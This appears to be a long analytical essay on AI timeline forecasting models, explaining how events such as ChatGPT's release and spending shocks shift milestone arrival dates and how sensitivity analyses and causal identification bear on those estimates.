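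The larger problem for estimating date shifts is that the model measures the top speed of progress, not when a later milestone arrives. Faster progress after a pause makes up some of the delay. The milestone would arrive earlier only if the run with the pause overtook the run without one, which the author did not test. "Backfire" here means a more abrupt takeoff, which could be worse for safety even if it comes later.

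### What the investment boom adds

AI investment has grown greatly since the exchange. OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, five times the sum that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. This growth does not by itself show that Habryka was right, or even too cautious.

The boom makes a large reaction to visible progress more plausible than it seemed in January 2023, when the two were discussing a few per cent. In the brought-forward model, a larger rise in growth produces a larger shift, up to the limit of three and a half months. But when growth is faster, a given percentage increase amounts to less time.

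We also can't tell from the boom what became of the original $10 billion. If that money had grown as fast as OpenAI's spending on compute, about 2.2-fold a year, it would have been over $100 billion by 2026. If it was a single payment, it would now be a very small part of the total. Both cases are consistent with the same total investment.

The growth of frontier training compute is a little evidence against a large effect. Epoch AI describes this growth since 2020 as a single trend of about fivefold a year, which began well before ChatGPT. If the release had sharply raised growth, we might expect the trend to steepen noticeably around 2023. But growth could have slowed without ChatGPT, since each tenfold increase is harder to pay for than the last, and the release may have brought in the money that kept the trend going.

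Quartz notes that the lead in AI has changed hands many times since 2022, as companies matched each other's breakthroughs within months. That fits Christiano's view that someone else would soon have released a similar product. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT's effect on investment, because rivals may be catching up quickly with money that was invested because of ChatGPT.

Suppose ChatGPT raised the growth of compute from fourfold to fivefold a year. If nothing else would ever have caused that increase, a milestone four years away arrives four to seven months earlier, as in the earlier example. If GPT-4 would have caused the same increase in March 2023, the milestone arrives only 9 to 15 days earlier. The spending observed since the release is the same in both cases.

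## Which parameters the date shift depends on

The estimated effect of ChatGPT's release depends heavily on whether GPT-4 would have caused the same boom without it. That assumption doesn't affect the forecast arrival date, because it concerns only the run without ChatGPT. Published sensitivity analyses mostly test how parameters change the arrival date, so they don't directly show which parameters change the difference between two runs.

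### A parameter can matter for one and not the other

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* refits Davidson's Full Takeoff Model to newer data. It raises the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. It also lowers the effective compute needed for AGI from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that AI can already do roughly 1–10% of the tasks in AI research. Together, these changes move the model's date for full automation to around 2030.

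A simple calculation separates the two changes. It assumes steady growth from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of 2022, about the size of the largest training run when Davidson wrote.

| Effective compute needed | Growth per year | Arrival date | Shift from 5% more effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2.5× | Late 2050 | 19 days |
| 10³² FLOP | 2.5× | Late 2040 | 19 days |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 12× | Autumn 2032 | 7 days |
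| 10³² FLOP | 12× | Late 2028 | 7 days |

The threshold changes only the arrival date, while growth changes both the date and the shift. Other parameters change only the shift. For example, if half of the extra compute is gone by the time the milestone arrives, every shift in the last column roughly halves, and the arrival dates stay the same.

### Sensitivity of the arrival date

For the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The effective compute needed for AGI mattered most, followed by the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The penalty for doing research in parallel and the returns to software research came next. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, describes this analysis as "superficial" in *An Interactive Model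 of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The ranking applies to the length of takeoff, from 20% to 100% automation, and doesn't carry over to arrival dates. With the AGI requirement held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because AI becomes useful for research earlier.

For dates, Davidson compares three AGI requirements in his own model and in Cotra's:

| Effective compute needed for AGI | Cotra's model | Full Takeoff Model |
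|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

We can also roughly estimate the date shift from this table, since having 5% more effective compute is much like needing 5% less. In the Full Takeoff Model, a thousandfold higher requirement delays AGI by six years, or two years per factor of ten. A 5% gain is about 2% of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so it brings AGI forward by about 15 days. Both steps in the table give this figure, even though the AGI date moves by 12 years across them.

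In Cotra's model, the first step implies a shift of 18 days and the second a shift of 31 days. The second is larger because growth has slowed by the 2050s. These figures are approximate because the dates are whole years and because Davidson widened the FLOP gap along with the requirement, which probably makes the delays in his model look smaller.

Other assumptions move Davidson's dates by a few years each. Software progress faster than his conservative assumption of a 2.5-year doubling time would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Letting AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer would bring AGI forward by about five years. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that this last effect is so large, and so likely to be real, that the model should include it by default.

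Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, and repeated the exercise with a lower distribution for the AGI requirement:

| Share of simulations that have reached full automation | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

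The two parameters that most delay 99% automation of AI research in Kwa's model for METR are β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how slowly automation spreads as effective compute grows. A β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, moves the median date only from 2032 to 2034. Slow automation pushes the median into 2036 only if raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. The split between labour and compute has little effect on the date, because Kwa expects both to grow quickly.

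Kwa's two main parameters, the speed of automation and β, have little direct effect on the shift. The speed of automation doesn't appear in the model's date-shift formula. At Kwa's current growth rates, a lasting 5% rise in compute shifts the date by 16 days if β is 0.3 and by 17 days if β is 1. Both parameters affect the shift indirectly by changing when the milestone arrives, since compute grows more slowly in later years. On Kwa's compute path, delaying the milestone from 2032 to 2036 raises the shift from about 26 to 29 days.

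In the AI Futures Model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" has a much larger effect on dates. It determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. According to Kwa, it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo reports that assuming equally hard doublings, instead of ever easier ones, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Combining the same assumption with a recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

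This parameter helps set the effective compute needed for the milestone, so it works much like a threshold. Suppose changing it delays the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and compute follows Kwa's path, growing 2.6-fold a year in 2028 and about 1.5-fold a year in 2049. In the compute-driven limit, a lasting 5% rise in compute then makes the milestone arrive roughly 19 days earlier if it was due in 2028 and 45 days earlier if it was due in 2049, so the 21-year delay changes the shift by less than a month.

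The AI Futures Project was surprised to get similar dates whether it set this threshold by time horizon, coding uplift or revenue. This agreement is some reason to trust the date, but we learn little from it about the shift, because the three methods differ mostly in where they put the threshold.

Changing the equations can matter as much as changing the parameters. Between the AI Futures Project's two models, correcting the feedback loop and adding experiment compute moved the date of full coding automation about three years later, while new parameter estimates moved it by only about one. A Monte Carlo analysis that keeps the equations fixed misses the uncertainty about which equations are right.

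### How to run the analysis for a shift

To find out which parameters matter for the shift, a modeller can use paired simulation:

1. Draw one value for every parameter, including those that describe the shock, such as how long the extra spending lasts.
2. Run the baseline and check that it fits past data.
3. Run the counterfactual with the same parameters, changing only the input under study.
4. Record both arrival dates and the difference between them.
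5. Repeat with new draws, then compare the shifts across low and high values of each parameter.

Pairing makes the estimate far more precise. Suppose the arrival dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, which is plausible for the Full Takeoff Model. If a modeller compares 10,000 baseline runs with 10,000 separately drawn counterfactual runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 100 days, far too large to detect a two-week shift. If the modeller pairs the runs instead, and the shifts between paired runs have a standard deviation of ten days, the standard error is under three hours.

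The simulation also has to calculate dates precisely enough to detect small shifts. If dates are reported to the nearest tenth of a year, as in Davidson's tables, a two-week shift may not show up. The modeller can interpolate between time steps to find when the threshold is crossed, or simulate a larger shock and scale the result down.

In step 5, the other parameters should keep varying. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* criticises Davidson's importance analysis for holding them at their defaults, because a parameter may matter much more when another one is high. It asks for each parameter's effect averaged over the values of the others, and for the effects of pairs of parameters. Kwa's analysis already averages effects on dates this way, by sampling the other parameters from their full ranges.

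### Why not subtract the medians?

Subtracting one scenario's median date from another's can give a misleading estimate of the shift. The same problem appears between two milestones in the Full Takeoff Model's results. The median date for 20% automation is 2038.3 and the median for full automation is 2043.3, five years later. But when Davidson measures the time between the two within each run, the median is 2.9 years. Part of the difference arises because the 2.9-year figure leaves out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100. The rest arises because, as Davidson notes for another table, the medians of two quantities generally come from different runs.

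For a small shock, the difference between medians is roughly the average shift among runs that arrive near the median date, so it leaves out shifts in early and late arrivals. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year in 60% of runs, where the milestone comes early, and 1.5-fold in the other 40%, where it comes late. In the compute-driven limit, a lasting 5% rise in compute brings the milestone forward by 13 days in the first group and 44 days in the second. The medians with and without the rise both fall in the first group, so their difference is 13 days, but the average shift across all runs is 25 days.

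Subtracting averages does give the average shift, if every run arrives. Often some don't.

### Runs that never reach the milestone

More than a tenth of the runs in Davidson's main Monte Carlo analysis haven't reached full automation by 2100, when the simulation ends. If neither run in a pair reaches full automation by then, the shift is unknown, and recording both dates as 2100 wrongly sets it to zero. Runs with late arrivals tend to have slow growth, which makes shifts larger, so these false zeros will usually bias the average shift downward.

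Dropping the missing runs from each scenario separately is worse. Suppose AI arrives in nine of ten baseline runs, in 2040 on average, and would arrive just after 2100 in the tenth. A shock brings all ten arrivals forward by a tenth of a year, which moves the last one to just before 2100. The baseline average is 2040, but the counterfactual average includes the late run and comes to 2045.9, so a shock that sped up every run seems to cause a delay of almost six years.

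The best solution is to keep simulating until AI arrives in both runs of each pair. If it never arrives in some runs, for example because software has reached a ceiling, the modeller should report the share of such runs and average the shift only over pairs in which it arrives in both. Alternatively, the modeller can report the change in the probability of arrival by a given year, which uses every run. If the baseline probability is rising by five percentage points a year around 2035, moving arrival 13 days earlier raises the probability of arrival by 2035 by about 0.2 points.

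### Refitting to past data

Changing a parameter usually changes what the model implies about the past as well as the future. Davidson therefore redrew any parameter set that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This lowered the median FLOP gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. He did not redraw the AGI requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted that distribution to reflect that transformative AI did not seem close, and counting that evidence again would give it too much weight.

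An analysis that skips refitting can also get the shift wrong. Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold. If compute drives all software progress, 1% more compute improves software by about 0.79%, and a lasting 5% rise in compute moves the arrival date by 13 days. A modeller who doubles the software response to 1.58% but leaves software growth at threefold gets a shift of 19 days. But with that response, the growth in compute alone would have improved software ninefold a year. If the modeller uses ninefold growth, the shift returns to 13 days. If the measured threefold growth is right, the higher response is possible only if something else was making software worse.

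The coding module of the AI Futures Model has three main unknowns that depend on each other: today's uplift, how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks, and the capability level of the Automated Coder. When the forecasters calibrate the model using uplift, they enter its current growth rate, which determines the capability level once the other two unknowns are fixed. Anyone who changes today's uplift therefore has to recalculate the capability level.

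New data can require modellers to refit again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the move in Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 partly to newly tested models, a new version of METR's time-horizon test and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. A faster trend should also make modellers reconsider how quickly effective compute is growing, and that growth rate does change the date shift.

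The modeller should fit only the run that represents what actually happened. For a past event such as ChatGPT's release, that is the run that includes the release. The run without the release has to keep the same parameters, so its results will differ from the historical record. Refitting it to the observed spending and progress would put back the effect that the counterfactual was supposed to remove.

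### One shock under sixteen sets of assumptions

No published analysis varies the parameters of a spending shock together with those of the model. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. An event raises the expected returns on AI investment by 10%, and four parameters each take a low and a high value:

- The investment elasticity is 0.2 or 1, so investment rises by 2% or 10%.
- Persistence, the share of that percentage increase that remains when the milestone arrives, is 10% or 100%.
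- The returns to research are 0.4 or 2.
- Compute grows 1.5-fold or fourfold a year from now until arrival.

The calculation assumes that compute rises by the same percentage as investment. As in the estimates for OpenAI, compute makes up two thirds of research input and researchers one third. The growth rate of staff is half that of compute on a logarithmic scale, so staff doubles when compute grows fourfold. With y for the extra compute that remains at arrival, g for the growth rate of compute and h for that of software,

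**date shift = (1 + ⅔ × returns) × ln(1 + y) / (g + h)**

**h = returns × (⅔ × g + ⅓ × ½ × g)**

For example, with fourfold growth, low returns, high elasticity and full persistence, y is 10%, g is 1.39 and h is 0.46. The shift is then 1.27 × 0.095 / 1.85 = 0.065 years, or 24 days.

| Persistence | Elasticity | Extra compute at arrival | 4× growth, low returns | 4× growth, high returns | 1.5× growth, low returns | 1.5× growth, high returns |
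|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% | 24 days | 22 days | 82 days | 75 days |
| 100% | 0.2 | 2% | 5.0 days | 4.6 days | 17 days | 16 days |
| 10% | 1 | 1% | 2.5 days | 2.3 days | 8.5 days | 7.8 days |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.2% | 12 hours | 11 hours | 1.7 days | 1.6 days |
| Baseline wait for a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute | | | 5.0 years | 2.5 years | 17 years | 8.5 years |

If compute grows fourfold a year, the low returns imply that software improves 1.6-fold a year, and the high returns imply tenfold. Both rates are close to the ends of the published range for past progress, so neither value for the returns is obviously ruled out. The table does not include any lasting improvements in algorithms from the temporary part of the spending.

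The largest date shift is almost 180 times the smallest. Persistence changes the shift by a factor of nearly ten, elasticity by nearly five, and growth by 3.4. The returns to research change the shift by less than 10%, though they halve the baseline wait. Persistence and elasticity don't affect the baseline wait at all, so a sensitivity analysis of arrival dates would rank last the two parameters that affect the shift most.

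This ranking partly reflects how wide the ranges are. Nobody has measured persistence or the investment elasticity for frontier AI, so both ranges are guesses. If we knew that the elasticity was between 0.5 and 0.6, the date shift would depend less on it than on growth.

The table also shows why the other parameters should vary. Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 1 adds about 65 days when growth is slow, returns are low and the extra compute lasts, but two days when growth is fast and only a tenth of the extra compute lasts. An analysis that held the other parameters at one default setting would report only one number from this range.

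The parameters probably aren't independent either. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis includes correlations, for example between the growth of spending in different areas of AI. For a spending shock, the correlation between growth and persistence may matter most, because a ceiling on spending both slows growth and removes the extra compute. The shifts of 75 and 82 days require slow growth with full persistence, so they may be the least realistic in the table.

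If all 16 combinations are equally likely, the average shift is 17 days and the median is about six. If slow growth always occurs with low persistence and fast growth with high persistence, the average falls to nine days, even though each parameter value is as likely as before.

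## Whether the models can support causal claims

All 16 sets of assumptions in the last example share one causal structure, in which experiments and researchers improve software. That structure is hard to confirm from historical data because spending, compute, staff and software efficiency have all grown together. The data show how fast AI improved, but not which input improved it. Economists call this an identification problem.

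### Different causes, same history

Suppose again that compute has grown fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold. Software might have improved because researchers have ideas at a steady rate regardless of spending, as in Cotra's model, or because more compute allowed more experiments. Or developers may have had the important algorithms for years, and those algorithms save more compute the larger the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

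Each explanation reproduces the past exactly, but they give different answers when compute changes:

| What improves software | Date shift, 5% more compute for training only | Date shift, 5% more compute for experiments only | Wait for a tenfold rise in effective compute if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing time | 7 days | None | 2.1 years |
| Experiments | 7 days | 6 days | 4.7 years |
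| Larger training runs | 13 days | None | Forever |

If compute kept growing, the tenfold rise would take 11 months in every row. The 4.7-year wait assumes that λ, the exponent for how well research runs in parallel, is 0.5. If λ is 1, the wait is about 12 years, and we can't tell from steady growth which value is right.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem to two formulas. In the first, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the second, capability is T multiplied by A or T, whichever is smaller, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If A has kept pace with T, both formulas give T² for every past year. They differ once compute stops growing, because better algorithms keep raising capability in the first formula, while capability stays at T² in the second. Cunningham and colleagues offer the second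 as an extreme case, but they think the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues rule out the first.

Those experiments can separate the explanations because they vary compute while keeping the algorithms fixed, which is rarely possible with historical data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, measures how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. It had too few starting models of very different sizes to test whether the compute savings depend on scale.

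### Companies choose their compute

Comparing companies could in principle show the effect of compute where the overall trend can't, but only if some companies had more compute for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects their progress. Companies decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments, so those that use more compute may also have better algorithms.

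*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how selection bias can distort the estimates in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate over time and are equally good at every company in a given year. If the companies with the most training data also have the best algorithms, the method attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data. The error can also go the other way, because a company with much better algorithms can lead the market without collecting as much data.

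In Whitfill's simulations, true algorithmic progress is 45% a year, but the method estimates 16.5% when the correlation between the amount of data and the hidden quality of algorithms is 0.5, and 93% when it is −0.5. One comparison suggests the real error is large. The exponent for how quickly more data reduces a model's errors is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the historical study. Taken at face value, this means the study overstates algorithmic progress ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

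Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the same problem in their study of whether compute can replace researchers. Their two models led to opposite conclusions, yet both fit the data closely, with R² values (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.86 and 0.98. The higher R² doesn't show which model is right, because the growth of training compute explains much of the variation by itself.

Whitfill suggests either assigning compute at random or finding an outside event, which might be an accident at a chip factory, that changed companies' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. Like Ho and Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues favour experiments with randomly assigned budgets, and suggest using AI systems as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

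Even the survey could help estimate parameters that growth rates don't determine. If managers said that doubling compute would speed up progress by 60%, the elasticity would be about 0.68. Their answer for doubling both inputs would give an estimate of λ, and therefore of how quickly the effect of a pulse fades. But managers would be guessing, and none of these methods would measure how investors respond to an event.

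### The Llama and Qwen test

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their time-horizon model with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms. If the theory is right, a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

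They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute that an efficient training run would have needed for the same result, the R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens at the top fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, because the data cover only two model families.

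The test supports the link from compute to time horizon for a given set of algorithms. It can't show whether more compute leads to better algorithms, because the comparison keeps the algorithms fixed. Whitfill and colleagues note that it doesn't distinguish their model from others in which the slope is constant.

Their forecast of a slowdown depends heavily on the untested link. The measured slope, η, is about 0.45, but the forecast assumes that 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 1%, with the remaining 0.55% coming from better software. If software would have improved anyway, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by 23% rather than 50%. In the earlier reconstruction with round numbers, the delay to a one-month time horizon at 50% success would then be about eight months instead of 3.6 years. The Llama and Qwen data are equally consistent with either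 delay.

### The forecasting record

The Full Takeoff Model's original dates now look late. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for AGI, and the interactive version's default settings put full automation around 2040. Refitting the model to newer data moved full automation to around 2030. Faster growth in compute and software alone would have moved it to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement alone would have moved it to 2032.

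The faster growth came from measurements, and the lower requirement from a rough estimate of what AI could already do. Neither tests whether the model turns correct inputs into a correct date, since full automation hasn't happened yet. But the record shows that a detailed model can be badly wrong about growth, which also determines how far the date shifts.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of a path to superintelligence in 2027. In August 2026, it found that progress had run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures used. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

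This is a good result for such a specific scenario, although the forecasters graded themselves and some of the measures are their own estimates. Their largest error was expecting public attention to AI to grow much more than it did, at least in the survey they used. They also predicted that China would merge its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. These errors matter for estimating shifts in arrival dates because attention and competition are two of the main ways an event could change AI spending.

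The dates from the group's models have been less stable. Corrections to the original timelines model moved one forecaster's median for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding quickly and cheaply, from August 2027 to November 2029. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced that model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later. Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier again.

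Even a perfect forecasting record would not show that a model correctly predicts how a change in spending or attention would move the arrival date. METR's trend line, which has time horizons doubling every seven months, described 2019 to 2025 well, but it doesn't include compute, so no change in spending would move the arrival date in a simulation based on it. The three explanations of software progress in the table forecast the same dates as long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year, so the accuracy of those forecasts would not show which explanation is right.

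The models' forecasts diverge only when compute growth departs from its trend. If OpenAI's compute growth slows around 2028, as its plans implied, we will learn more from the next few years of time-horizon data than we did from the previous ten. The reason for the slowdown will matter, though. If investors cut spending because algorithms have stopped improving, slow progress will follow slower compute growth even if compute has no effect on algorithms.

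### Titotal and the AI 2027 timelines model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Part of the critique concerned a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon on the same date whether AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or a nanosecond.

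This property also affects how far a change moves the arrival date. Suppose a new method doubles today's time horizon, and the milestone is a time horizon of ten years. In the model, the first doubling after the start takes 4.5 months whatever the starting time horizon, and later doublings are shorter. The method therefore removes only the last and shortest doubling, which saves less than a month. If the length of each doubling depended on the time horizon already reached, the method would remove the first doubling and save 4.5 months. Both versions give the same baseline forecast.

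AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends a curve of this general kind. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build one, the doublings must get easier at some point. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the doublings depend on capability rather than on the time since the simulation began, so it supports the version in which the new method saves 4.5 months.

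Another criticism was that the model fit the past poorly. When run backwards, it implied that AI had sped up research by about two thirds since 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the effect at 3–30%. The AI Futures Project traced most of the discrepancy to a bug and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing the bug made the median about nine months later.

The critique also showed six curves that arguably fit the time-horizon data. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders range from within a year to never. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit, but replies that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

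That is a fair defence of publishing a forecast, but it applies less well to date shifts. All six curves depend only on time, so even the best one could not be used to estimate the effect of spending. Building a causal model can at least require people to state how long extra spending lasts and whether it improves software, as happened in the argument over ChatGPT.

### Testing the feedback loop

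Adding more causes makes a model more complex, and Kwa warns in the note for METR that complex models can be more accurate but are also easier to overfit, which means adjusting them so closely to past data that they forecast badly. Kwa would like to test even the eight-parameter model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible. The model is mainly about AI automating AI research, and there was very little automation before 2025, so a model with no feedback loop would fit those years about as well.

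Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the loop directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They estimate that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more compute or staff if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%.

The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came during those 16 points, productivity rose only 9% per point, and the staff probably overestimated the gain. The loop therefore seems to have been too weak, on average, to sustain itself over this period. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

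### Greenblatt's review of GATE

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the GATE paper in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, after about three hours of reading. Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how automation earns money that pays for chip factories, but called some of its assumptions "fatal" because they effectively ignore AI that is much faster or better than people at research. Greenblatt also objected that GATE doesn't separate compute for experiments from compute for training and running models. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median forecast.

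For a small spending shock today, it may matter little that the model leaves out superhuman researchers, at least if the milestone comes before AI takes over research. The lack of experiment compute matters immediately. If experiments drive software progress, 5% more training compute and 5% more experiment compute each move the date by about a week, but through different routes and with different delays. A model that doesn't separate the two can't show what happens when a company moves chips from one use to the other. Epoch AI warns against treating GATE's results as precise predictions, but that doesn't resolve this problem, because the model is missing a cause.

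### What the models leave out

The models also leave out data. Under the usual rule for efficient training, which increases data and model size equally, 5% more compute needs about 2.5% more data. The formulas overstate the effect of extra compute if good data is scarce, and understate the effect of a spending shock if the money also buys better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, but they found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data.

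Most of the models also derive every milestone from a single capability scale, so anything that brings one forward brings the others forward too. Cunningham and colleagues consider a split between narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, and the broad abilities that matter to the economy. If a laboratory spends new money mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, the Automated Coder could arrive earlier with little change in TED-AI's arrival date.

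A shock can also change how companies behave, and with it the parameters that a modeller estimated from their past behaviour. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates of the returns to research from its 2022–2024 budgets don't include that use. The company in Whitfill's example has much better algorithms. If it only wants to stay ahead of its rivals, it may respond to a free improvement in software by spending less on scaling up, which would cancel part of the gain.

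Governments and local communities also respond. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. An event that makes AI more prominent may attract both investors and opponents, but a simulation that only raises spending leaves out the opponents. If compute grows fourfold a year and drives software progress, delaying every new data centre by 13 days would cancel the effect of 5% more compute.
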